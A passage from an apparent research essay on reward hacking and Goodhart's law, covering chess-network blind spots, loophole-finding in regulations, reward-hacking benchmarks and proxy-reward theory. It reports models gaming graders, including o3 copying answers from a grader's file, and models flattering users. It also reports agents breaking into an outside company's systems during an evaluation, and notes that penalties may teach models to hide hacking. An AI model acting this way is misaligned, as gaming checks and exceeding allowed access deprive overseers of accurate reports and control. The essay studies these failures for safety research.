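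The failures cluster on surprising moves, but the network could represent most of the moves it failed to play. In a larger collection of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the game's outcome predicted a better result for the winning move than for the chosen one in 97.0 percent of cases. The network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered its internal signals to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. They conclude that a tendency to play safe, which is sensible in most games, overrides the right move in unusual ones.

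Not all networks have that habit. Chess masters who reviewed the DeepMind transformer's games found that it often sacrificed pieces, sometimes unsoundly, and that it usually lost to other programs because of a single tactical blunder. The two networks learned from different games and different targets, which probably matters more here than any general preference for smooth functions. Networks of both kinds solve about nine-tenths of the puzzles, which each have a single winning line, and they would solve far fewer if networks generally missed abrupt exceptions.

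Miłosz and colleagues found that the Chessformer network ranked the right move second in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed. Even a brief comparison of the top two moves might correct many of these errors.

### What a list of discovered exploits leaves out

Because of the selection effect described earlier, nobody can calculate a comparable failure rate from reports of reward hacking. A list of 20 exploits found in training would look the same whether the environment contained only those 20 or contained 1,000, in which case training missed 98 percent of them.

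Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many exploits exist. Suppose one finds 20 exploits, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second search found half of the exploits on the first list, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. But this assumes that all exploits are equally easy to find. An exploit that both searches almost never produce won't appear on either list or raise the estimate.

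Measuring misses therefore requires a task where researchers know the answers in advance. Chess is such a task, but its reward isn't flawed. The designers want the policy to win, so missing a checkmate shows a lack of skill, not a missed exploit. The puzzle results show how much reward a policy can miss when the best action changes abruptly between similar states, but not whether exploits are harder or easier to learn than good chess moves.

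### How search and training feed each other

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela use a network to guide a search and then use the search to train the network. For each position, the network gives every legal move a prior probability and estimates who will win. *Monte Carlo tree search* then examines one line of play at a time. At each step it picks the move a that maximizes

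Q(a) + cP(a)√N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average estimated result of the lines examined so far that begin with a, n(a) is the number of those lines, N is the total number of lines for all moves, P(a) is the prior probability of a, and c controls how widely the search explores. The search examines a move early if its prior is high, and examines it more if the results are good.

A low prior can keep the search from trying a winning move for a long time. Suppose a solid move has an average result of 0.6, and the search assumes 0.5 for a sacrifice it hasn't tried. If c is 1 and we ignore the solid move's own bonus, which shrinks as the search returns to it, the search tries the sacrifice once P√N exceeds 0.1. This takes about 100 lines with a prior of 1 percent and about 10,000 with a prior of 0.1 percent, because the search needed grows with the inverse square of the prior.

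Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela solved the forgotten puzzles with enough search, but it needed more search when the priors came from the network's final layer than when they came from the layer before it.

During training, the network learns to match its prior probabilities to the share of search lines that began with each move. Once the search finds a strong sacrifice, most lines begin with it, so its prior rises. In similar positions, the search then tries the sacrifice right away and can spend its effort on the moves that follow. After enough rounds of search and training, the network plays the sacrifice without any search.

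The gap between policy and search then moves to positions that need longer lines or seldom occur in self-play. The decline from mates in one to mates in five fits this pattern, as do the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its lines went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the policy the right move, but the researchers think the positions most likely never came up.

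Training a policy to find the moves it misses can also make it worse at full games. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the Chessformer network on puzzles alone. It solved 68.0 percent of the hardest puzzles, up from 60.0 percent, but its rating in full games fell by about 258 points.

They also tried reinforcement learning without search, in which the network played itself for 2,000 training steps. Their preferred version penalized the network for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. Accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent on all puzzles and from 77 to 81 percent on mates in four. Training recovered no puzzles in which the original network had given the winning move less than about a 5 percent chance. A move with a 4 percent chance still comes up once in 25 attempts on average, so the limit probably reflects the short training run as well as poor exploration.

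Without the penalty, training made the policy even less likely to play the rarest solutions. The typical probability that moves sampled from the policy would play out a whole mate in five fell to 7 percent of its original value, although overall puzzle accuracy hardly changed. A policy's average score can therefore rise while it becomes less likely to play long, unusual plans.

Run-time search recovered most of what these policies missed. With 400 search steps per move, Leela's failure rate on DeepMind's puzzles fell from 11.4 percent to 0.4 percent, and AlphaZero's from 43.9 to 4.4 percent. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one engine was rated 1,658 when it played its policy's first choice and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Returns diminished, with the last tenfold increase in search adding only 137 points. A much smaller network trained to imitate the original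 reached 2,873 with the same amount of search, so search didn't recover everything lost in the imitation.

Better policies do not make search unnecessary. *Chessformer* reports that the new network also strengthened Leela's full engine, which uses search, and that engines using the network won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish competed.

Search also helps less when the network misjudges the positions that the search reaches. In one comparison of small networks in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), an agent that used 100 steps of tree search rated 1,469, while the plain policy rated 1,467. A network trained to predict future moves beat a one-step policy by 653 points and a tree-search agent by 542. A good policy can sometimes beat a weaker one that searches. *CHSM8* reports that search added about 310 points to ChessLFM's rating but made each move take 30 times as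 long. Two of the paper's own models, which don't search, rated about 100 points below ChessLFM with search when tested against Stockfish, but took 57.5 and 59.7 percent of the points against it in direct matches.

### Training against sampling on loopholes

Chess programs know the rules, so they can simulate exactly where a sequence of moves leads. A language model that writes a plan for a company or a piece of software usually has no such simulator. It can reason in writing before it answers, but this has been a much weaker kind of search, at least in chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported in April that no known language model had reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. At the time, Stockfish and Leela were rated 3,652 and 3,444.

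*Best-of-n sampling*, a simpler method, draws n answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the probability of finding each exploit in each draw. Reinforcement learning can make an exploit more likely after the model first finds it, but it can also make other exploits rarer, as it did with some correct solutions in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on loopholes in regulations. They built 72 simulated environments, each with a set of rules, a role for the model and a way of scoring outcomes. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote a plan to earn a high score. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into actions and calculated the result.

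The environments came in three groups. The researchers made 32 *historical* environments by taking real regulations and removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. They made 20 *synthetic* ones by planting loopholes in invented regulations, then made 20 *fictional* ones by rewriting those invented regulations as the rules of imaginary worlds.

The researchers measured *recall*, the share of known loopholes that a method found, averaged across environments. A loophole counted as found if at least one of the method's plans exploited the gap that the corresponding amendment closes. The researchers used Gemini to judge the matches, and its labels agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 checked pairs.

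All four methods in the table were allowed the same number of attempts. During reinforcement learning, whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it to the prompt, so the model had to find another. Iterative prompting used the same growing list of rules without changing the model's weights. The evolutionary method combined and altered earlier plans. Best-of-n made all its attempts at once, with no new rules.

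| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Reinforcement learning found about 8 percentage points more of the historical and synthetic loopholes than best-of-n, but fewer of the fictional ones by a similar margin. Neither method therefore finds more loopholes in general. Liu and colleagues point out that the planted loopholes in the synthetic and fictional rules soon run out, whereas a model can keep finding new ones in real regulations. This may explain why training gains less on the planted loopholes, but not why it does worse than simple sampling on the fictional rules. Training may have narrowed the range of plans the model produced, while independent samples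 stayed varied.

A transfer test gives this some support. The researchers trained the model only on historical rules and then tested it on the other two groups. Its best checkpoint found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than models trained directly on those groups, so the model could evidently find loopholes that direct training had missed. But picking the best of several checkpoints by its test result overstates the method's performance.

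The comparison with best-of-n also changes two things at once, since only reinforcement learning received the added rules. Iterative prompting is the better comparison for measuring the effect of changing the weights. Reinforcement learning beat it by 18 percentage points on the historical rules, about 5 on the synthetic ones and only 1 on the fictional ones. The historical rules are real regulations, whose loopholes people have discussed in news reports, forums and policy documents. The model may have read about some of these loopholes before reinforcement learning began, so the training may have made existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

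The researchers knew the loopholes beforehand, so these figures also show how many each method missed. Reinforcement learning missed about 39 percent of the historical loopholes and 48 percent of the others. Best-of-n missed 46, 56 and 39 percent. But recall counts every loophole equally, whatever its reward, so a method could miss many small loopholes and still find the most profitable one. In an environment about social-media engagement, iterative prompting reached a top score of 720, and reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that.

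A plan can also achieve high recall by giving varied advice, without making a separate discovery for each amendment it matches. In an environment about airline tickets, a single-paragraph plan matched nine of the ten known amendments. Its advice was to book a flight with a connection in the city where the traveller wanted to stop, take only hand luggage, compare fuel surcharges and keep frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings.

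Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the list of known loopholes is incomplete. After removing near-duplicates, they could not match 12.8 percent of reinforcement learning's historical strategies, or about a third of its strategies in each of the other groups, to any known amendment. Some of these may be real but unlisted loopholes, and others may not work at all. The results also leave out any loopholes that regulators and all four methods missed.

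Some training changes were also meant to make loopholes harder to find. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed discovery of the first loophole but had little effect on recall. In three high-stakes environments, making the sampled plans less varied lowered recall from 0.70 to 0.57, the largest drop from any training change tested. This fits the earlier evidence that what a policy samples largely determines which exploits it finds.

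### Models with heavy reinforcement learning

In the regulation study, the model trained on the rules it was exploiting. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead tested 13 models that were already trained, released in 2024 and 2025. The models had to clean data, search logs, speed up programs or reconstruct files, and they could run commands and read files as they worked. Every task had an honest solution as well as shortcuts, such as reading answers from the grader's files. A separate program checked the logs of the models' runs for exploits.

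The closest comparison was between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning from the start. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5 percent). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four kinds of task.

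OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9 percent of cases, compared with 6.8 to 11.8 percent for four reasoning models that OpenAI trained with extended reinforcement learning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used none on the standard tasks. Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of a broader training programme for safety and helpfulness in these two models, so the amount of reinforcement learning alone doesn't determine how often a model uses exploits.

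Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison observational because the two models differ in all of their later training. They also differ at run time. Models trained heavily with reinforcement learning usually write out long chains of reasoning before they act. R1-Zero might exploit more because training taught it to, because it finds more shortcuts while reasoning, or both. Varying the length of one model's reasoning could help separate these explanations.

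Exploration at run time can uncover information that makes an exploit simple, as it did in one recorded case. OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log file, which takes about eight steps. It listed the contents of the task directory, saw the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them out in two steps. It had almost no chance of guessing the identifiers without looking. Once it had found the answers, the exploit needed only a short rule, much like copying the code in the example where the grader prints it at the end of each task.

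For models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was more efficient. EleutherAI's models, by contrast, seemed to find their first exploits by accident early in training. A model that can recognize a shortcut and reason about it can use it without having stumbled on it before.

Exploits became more common when the tasks became harder to solve honestly. Thaman made versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the available exploits unchanged. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 percent and o3 from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The increases for the two Claude models were not statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across models was.

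These rates measure how often models use exploits, not what share of the available exploits they could find. Thaman treats them as lower bounds because an unfamiliar exploit might not show up in the logs. A manual check of 50 runs that the program had marked as clean found no missed exploits, which is some evidence that the program catches common exploits but little evidence that it catches rare ones.

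### Agents that work for hours

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to find a loophole. If each action has a one in a thousand chance of revealing one, 500 actions have a 39 percent chance of revealing at least one. The agent can therefore find a loophole at run time even if it never found one in training. An agent that keeps notes and tries again after each failure can improve on these odds, because its later attempts build on what it has learned.

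Thaman's tests with chains of linked tasks only partly fit this picture. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, became moderately more common up to four and jumped at five, but levelled off at six and seven. The fifth task was the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself, and Thaman thinks this explains the jump. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, and even the longest chains were short compared with work that takes hours.

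METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's ability to do long tasks by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Cheating complicates this measure. Thaman notes that the test software in a 2025 study of long tasks by Kwa and colleagues didn't check for cheating, so an agent that hacked a task would have received a higher score.

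Suppose an agent completes 40 percent of ten-hour tasks honestly and passes another 20 percent by cheating. If evaluators count the cheating as success, the agent passes 60 percent, and its time horizon is longer than ten hours. If they count it as failure, the agent passes 40 percent, and its horizon is shorter. If they discard the cheating attempts, it passes half of the rest, and its horizon is ten hours. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating, and METR didn't consider them robust.

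Cheating can also extend outside the test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

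## Would missing the sharpest optima prevent the harm that Goodhart arguments predict?

If trained policies do miss the sharpest optima of their proxy rewards, a premise of Goodhart arguments is false. But much of the harm those arguments predict may occur at levels of proxy reward that ordinary training can reach.

### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse, a problem from decision analysis. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains both.

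The optimizer's curse affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably too high. In the article's example, five actions are worth 10 each, with a typical error of 2 in the estimates, and five are worth −20 each, with a typical error of 100. Picking the action with the highest estimate then selects one worth −20 about 90 percent of the time.

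Let V be what people value and U the measure an AI system maximizes. The system will tend to reach outcomes where U is far above V, because such outcomes are common among those with the highest U. According to the article, this should get worse as systems become more powerful, since a wider search has more chances to find errors and can exploit smaller ones. Gradient ascent doesn't avoid the problem, because errors in U also change the slope it follows.

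According to the Goodhart argument, if the measure U contains errors and a search is wide enough to reach extreme values of U, then at those values U is mostly error and V is low. The reply about neural networks is that training doesn't search that widely. If so, errors that appear only at extreme values do no harm, but errors elsewhere still can. In the example above, ten actions were enough for harm because the errors were large compared with the differences in V.

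Arbital's article on Goodhart's Curse says that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. If the proxy U and the true value V are positively correlated and jointly normal, for instance, choosing the highest U is still the best way to get a high V. The article tentatively suggests that the curse applies when U has many peaks, including one at the intended outcome, and the highest peak is somewhere else. For example, if a system maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness, making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, but making tiny molecular smiley faces would produce vastly more. This case favours the reply that networks miss narrow exploits, because a policy that missed the highest peak might settle on the intended one.

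### When true reward starts to fall

True reward can also fall when the proxy has no sharp peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its point, so the proxy and the true reward each have a direction of steepest increase. The angle between these directions measures how much the rewards disagree.

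If the angle is less than 90 degrees, a policy inside the polytope that moves in the proxy's direction raises both rewards at first. Eventually it reaches a face and has to turn, moving along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy. After that, the true reward may fall.

Suppose an agent divides its time between careful work, showy work and idleness. The true reward is 2 for careful work, 1 for showy work and 0 for idleness, while the proxy gives 1, 2 and 0. The angle between them is 60 degrees. An agent that starts with a third of its time on each earns 1 on both measures. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to replace idleness with showy work. When no idleness is left, the proxy has reached 1.67 and the true reward 1.33. The agent can then raise the proxy only by replacing careful work with showy work, which takes the proxy to 2 and the true reward back to 1.

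The final policy, "always do showy work", is the same in every situation, so a preference for smooth or simple functions wouldn't prevent it. But the loss is modest. The agent ends up no worse by the true reward than when it started, far from the disasters that Goodhart arguments predict.

In experiments on small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell as the proxy was optimized more strongly in 19.3 percent of cases. Each proxy was a blend of two random reward functions, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. It does show that a wrong proxy is often harmless even under strong optimization.

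Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training in time. Each time the path turns, the proxy gains less per unit of distance. If designers know that the angle is at most θ, the rule is to stop when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate in the proxy's steepest direction. In the example, sin 60° is about 0.87 and the rate halves at the turn, so training stops when no idleness is left. Designers who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20° would use a threshold of sin 20°, about 0.34, and continue to the end.

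The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the assumed angle might fall, even if the actual true reward would keep rising. A network's biases may also stop progress before the proxy reaches its maximum, but nothing makes them do so at the point where the true reward starts to fall.

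### Almost every proxy is hackable

Designers would not need to choose a stopping point if their proxy were safe at every level of optimization. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if changing the policy to raise the proxy never lowers the true reward. They prove that when policies can choose actions randomly, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

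Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks this policy lower while the true reward ranks it higher.

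The problem remains even among policies close to the proxy's maximum. Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99 percent of the time. It earns 1.99 on the proxy and 2.99 on the true reward. If it then always cleans the bedroom but stops cleaning the kitchen, the proxy rises by 0.01 and the true reward falls by 0.99.

Training might never make that change. The proxy rewards the robot for cleaning the bedroom every time, but neglecting the kitchen raises that reward only if it frees time for the other rooms. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they make no assumptions about the path optimization takes. The reply about neural networks is a claim about that path, so the theorem doesn't refute it.

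The theorem weakens the argument that a proxy is safe because some policies are out of reach. It applies to any set of policies that contains even a small open region of the space of all policies. A network restricted to special families of functions might not meet this condition, and for any finite set of policies some useful unhackable proxy exists. But designers would still need to find that proxy, which a bias towards smooth functions doesn't do for them.

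### Rare answers with enormous scores

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to keep a language model close to its starting point, where they expect the proxy to be accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the proxy's error is occasionally enormous. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

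Suppose the starting policy's errors are heavy-tailed, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. Suppose a second policy produces such answers once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaves the same. Its average proxy reward is at least 10 higher, but 99.9 percent of its answers are unchanged, so its average true reward may barely change. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02, roughly that of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time from a fair coin. If the threshold is instead a million and the second policy exceeds it once in 100,000 answers, the gain in average proxy reward is just as large, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003.

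Light-tailed errors remove this opportunity. If errors exceeded t with probability e^(−t), gaining 10 in the same way would require a KL divergence of about 10, no matter how rare the answers were. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

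It is a strong assumption that the goal and the error are independent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimizing the proxy first becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the relationship between goal and error matters too. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal value is low. Optimizing the proxy then drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

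Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high Starling scores. Using the best of these for 1 percent of a policy's answers would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13.

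This is evidence against catastrophic errors in those two models, though the search couldn't cover every possible sequence. Light tails don't prevent ordinary reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing a language model too far against a proxy reward lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true reward were not independent in that case.

Even with a heavy tail, the proof shows only that a harmful policy exists near the starting point, and training still has to find it. The reply to Goodhart arguments is strongest here, because an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear in training. But training can find smaller errors. The runs that Deng and colleagues recorded averaged about 59,000 rollouts. In that many rollouts, the largest error would typically be around 40 with the heavy tail above and around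 11 with the exponential tail.

### Flattery, length and other broad hacks

Many flaws in real reward models appear with ordinary answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They used four reward models and three language-model judges to compare the versions, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

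The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time. Language-model judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, but people mostly shared the reward models' preference for lists.

None of the four kinds of sharpness prevents a policy from exploiting these preferences. The policy can use rules such as "write more" or "agree with the user", which hardly vary between prompts. It can also adopt them gradually, because slightly more flattery may earn slightly more reward.

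Some of these preferences probably come from the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, labellers chose the one with the list 65.5 percent of the time. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets and found more emotional validation in the preferred answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. It therefore cautions against concluding that training on human preferences always produces flattery.

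Released models do flatter people. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 41.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on moral reasoning, 53.9 percent of GPT-5.4's and 67.7 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Claude's rate was 1.3 percent on economics questions and 0.3 percent on chemistry. These figures don't show how much of the praise came from reward training.

Flattery can reinforce people's mistakes, but it isn't the catastrophe that Yudkowsky has in mind. So a policy that misses sharp optima can still cause Goodhart harm through broad hacks like this one. That leaves open whether missing sharp optima prevents the worst harm, which may also lie at flat optima or at no peak at all.

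### The argument from delay

Defenders of the reply can accept all this and make a more modest claim. It may be enough that networks' biases delay the worst exploits and make simple, visible ones appear first. Developers would then see a chatbot flatter its users or a coding model overwrite its tests well before any policy learned an elaborate deception. They could correct the reward and continue training.

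Some evidence supports this order. More complicated exploits generally appeared later in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment. In the regulation study by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning tended to rediscover loopholes in the order that the real amendments had closed them. If regulators usually notice obvious loopholes first, then training apparently also finds the obvious ones first.

Penalizing detected hacks can also work. When Khalifa and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty for each hack they detected in their arithmetic game, the true reward recovered and kept improving. In programming, increasing the penalty reduced the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38 to 15 percent on one set of problems and from 14 to 3 percent on another.

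In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find flaws in a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal signals. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, so lessons from early exploits may help with later ones. Exploitation also transferred between domains, as a model trained to game coding rewards became more sycophantic without being directly rewarded for sycophancy.

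The argument depends on developers noticing the early exploits, but even a simple exploit may not be easy to see. A program can check whether a model edited a puzzle's files, but flattery is harder to catch because people often like it. *Sycophantic Praise* found that models mostly praised the user's answer or conclusion rather than the user, and general measures of sentiment may miss this kind of praise.

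A delay can also lead people to mistake a temporary limitation for a safe goal. Skalse and colleagues note that simple, good behaviour early in training may lead people to trust a proxy that later drives the true reward down. A thought experiment on Arbital describes a similar danger in a system that avoids risky actions because it is unsure what people value. As it learns more, it may become certain of a mistaken definition of value and stop listening to objections.

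### Does the delay last?

The most direct reply is that more computation shortens the delay in finding exploits, because longer training runs and run-time search can both reach rarer exploits. But no experiment has yet measured how much either method shortens the delay for the kind of exploit that most worries people who make Goodhart arguments.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to show, when questioned directly, that they had learned how the grader could be exploited. The hacking rate was 48 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one.

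*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in programming agents when it compared their scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores because they were more likely to implement the specification as intended. The gap never disappeared. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, since they also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It is therefore not a general finding that larger models reach exploits sooner.

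### What correction leaves behind

Fixing a visible exploit may shift the policy to one that is harder to see. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty for long answers. The average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

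The group attributes this to correlations between unwanted features. For example, a penalty on length also discourages expressions of doubt, because hedging makes an answer longer. Scores on a standard multiple-choice test did not change, so developers who checked only length and that test would have thought the correction had worked.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful reward correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere. This holds even if evaluators know the true reward of every answer in the set. Evaluators have to examine the answers that the policy gives after training on the corrected reward, and measure features that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published methods that the group surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift, though 12 reported better true performance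 after training.

Liu and colleagues saw this process continue for longer, with their model moving on to subtler loopholes as the list of added rules grew. Some of its strategies matched reforms that people had proposed but not yet enacted. The process didn't reach a point where no exploits were left. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that, outside the laboratory, new hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. They also warn that penalizing whatever a monitor detects can teach a model to hide its hacking.

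These results show that correction can replace one exploit with another. They don't show that the later exploits are more dangerous, and in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments a simple penalty improved the true reward. The prediction that repeated correction will eventually leave only catastrophic exploits is still conjecture.

### The same bias hides good solutions

Developers also have a reason to weaken this protection. A policy that misses jagged or rare exploits will miss legitimate solutions of the same kind, such as the sacrifices that chess networks overlooked or the full laps that training missed in the boat race. Anyone who wants a policy to prove difficult theorems or find unusual bugs will try to make it better at discovering rare, high-reward behaviour.

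Researchers already respond to this incentive with methods such as Fourier features, and GRPO's normalization also gives rare successes more weight. It is less certain that such methods will uncover the worst exploits, because they help policies find the intended solutions that compete with exploits too. Which effect is larger will depend on the task, and researchers have hardly tested this outside programming and simple games.
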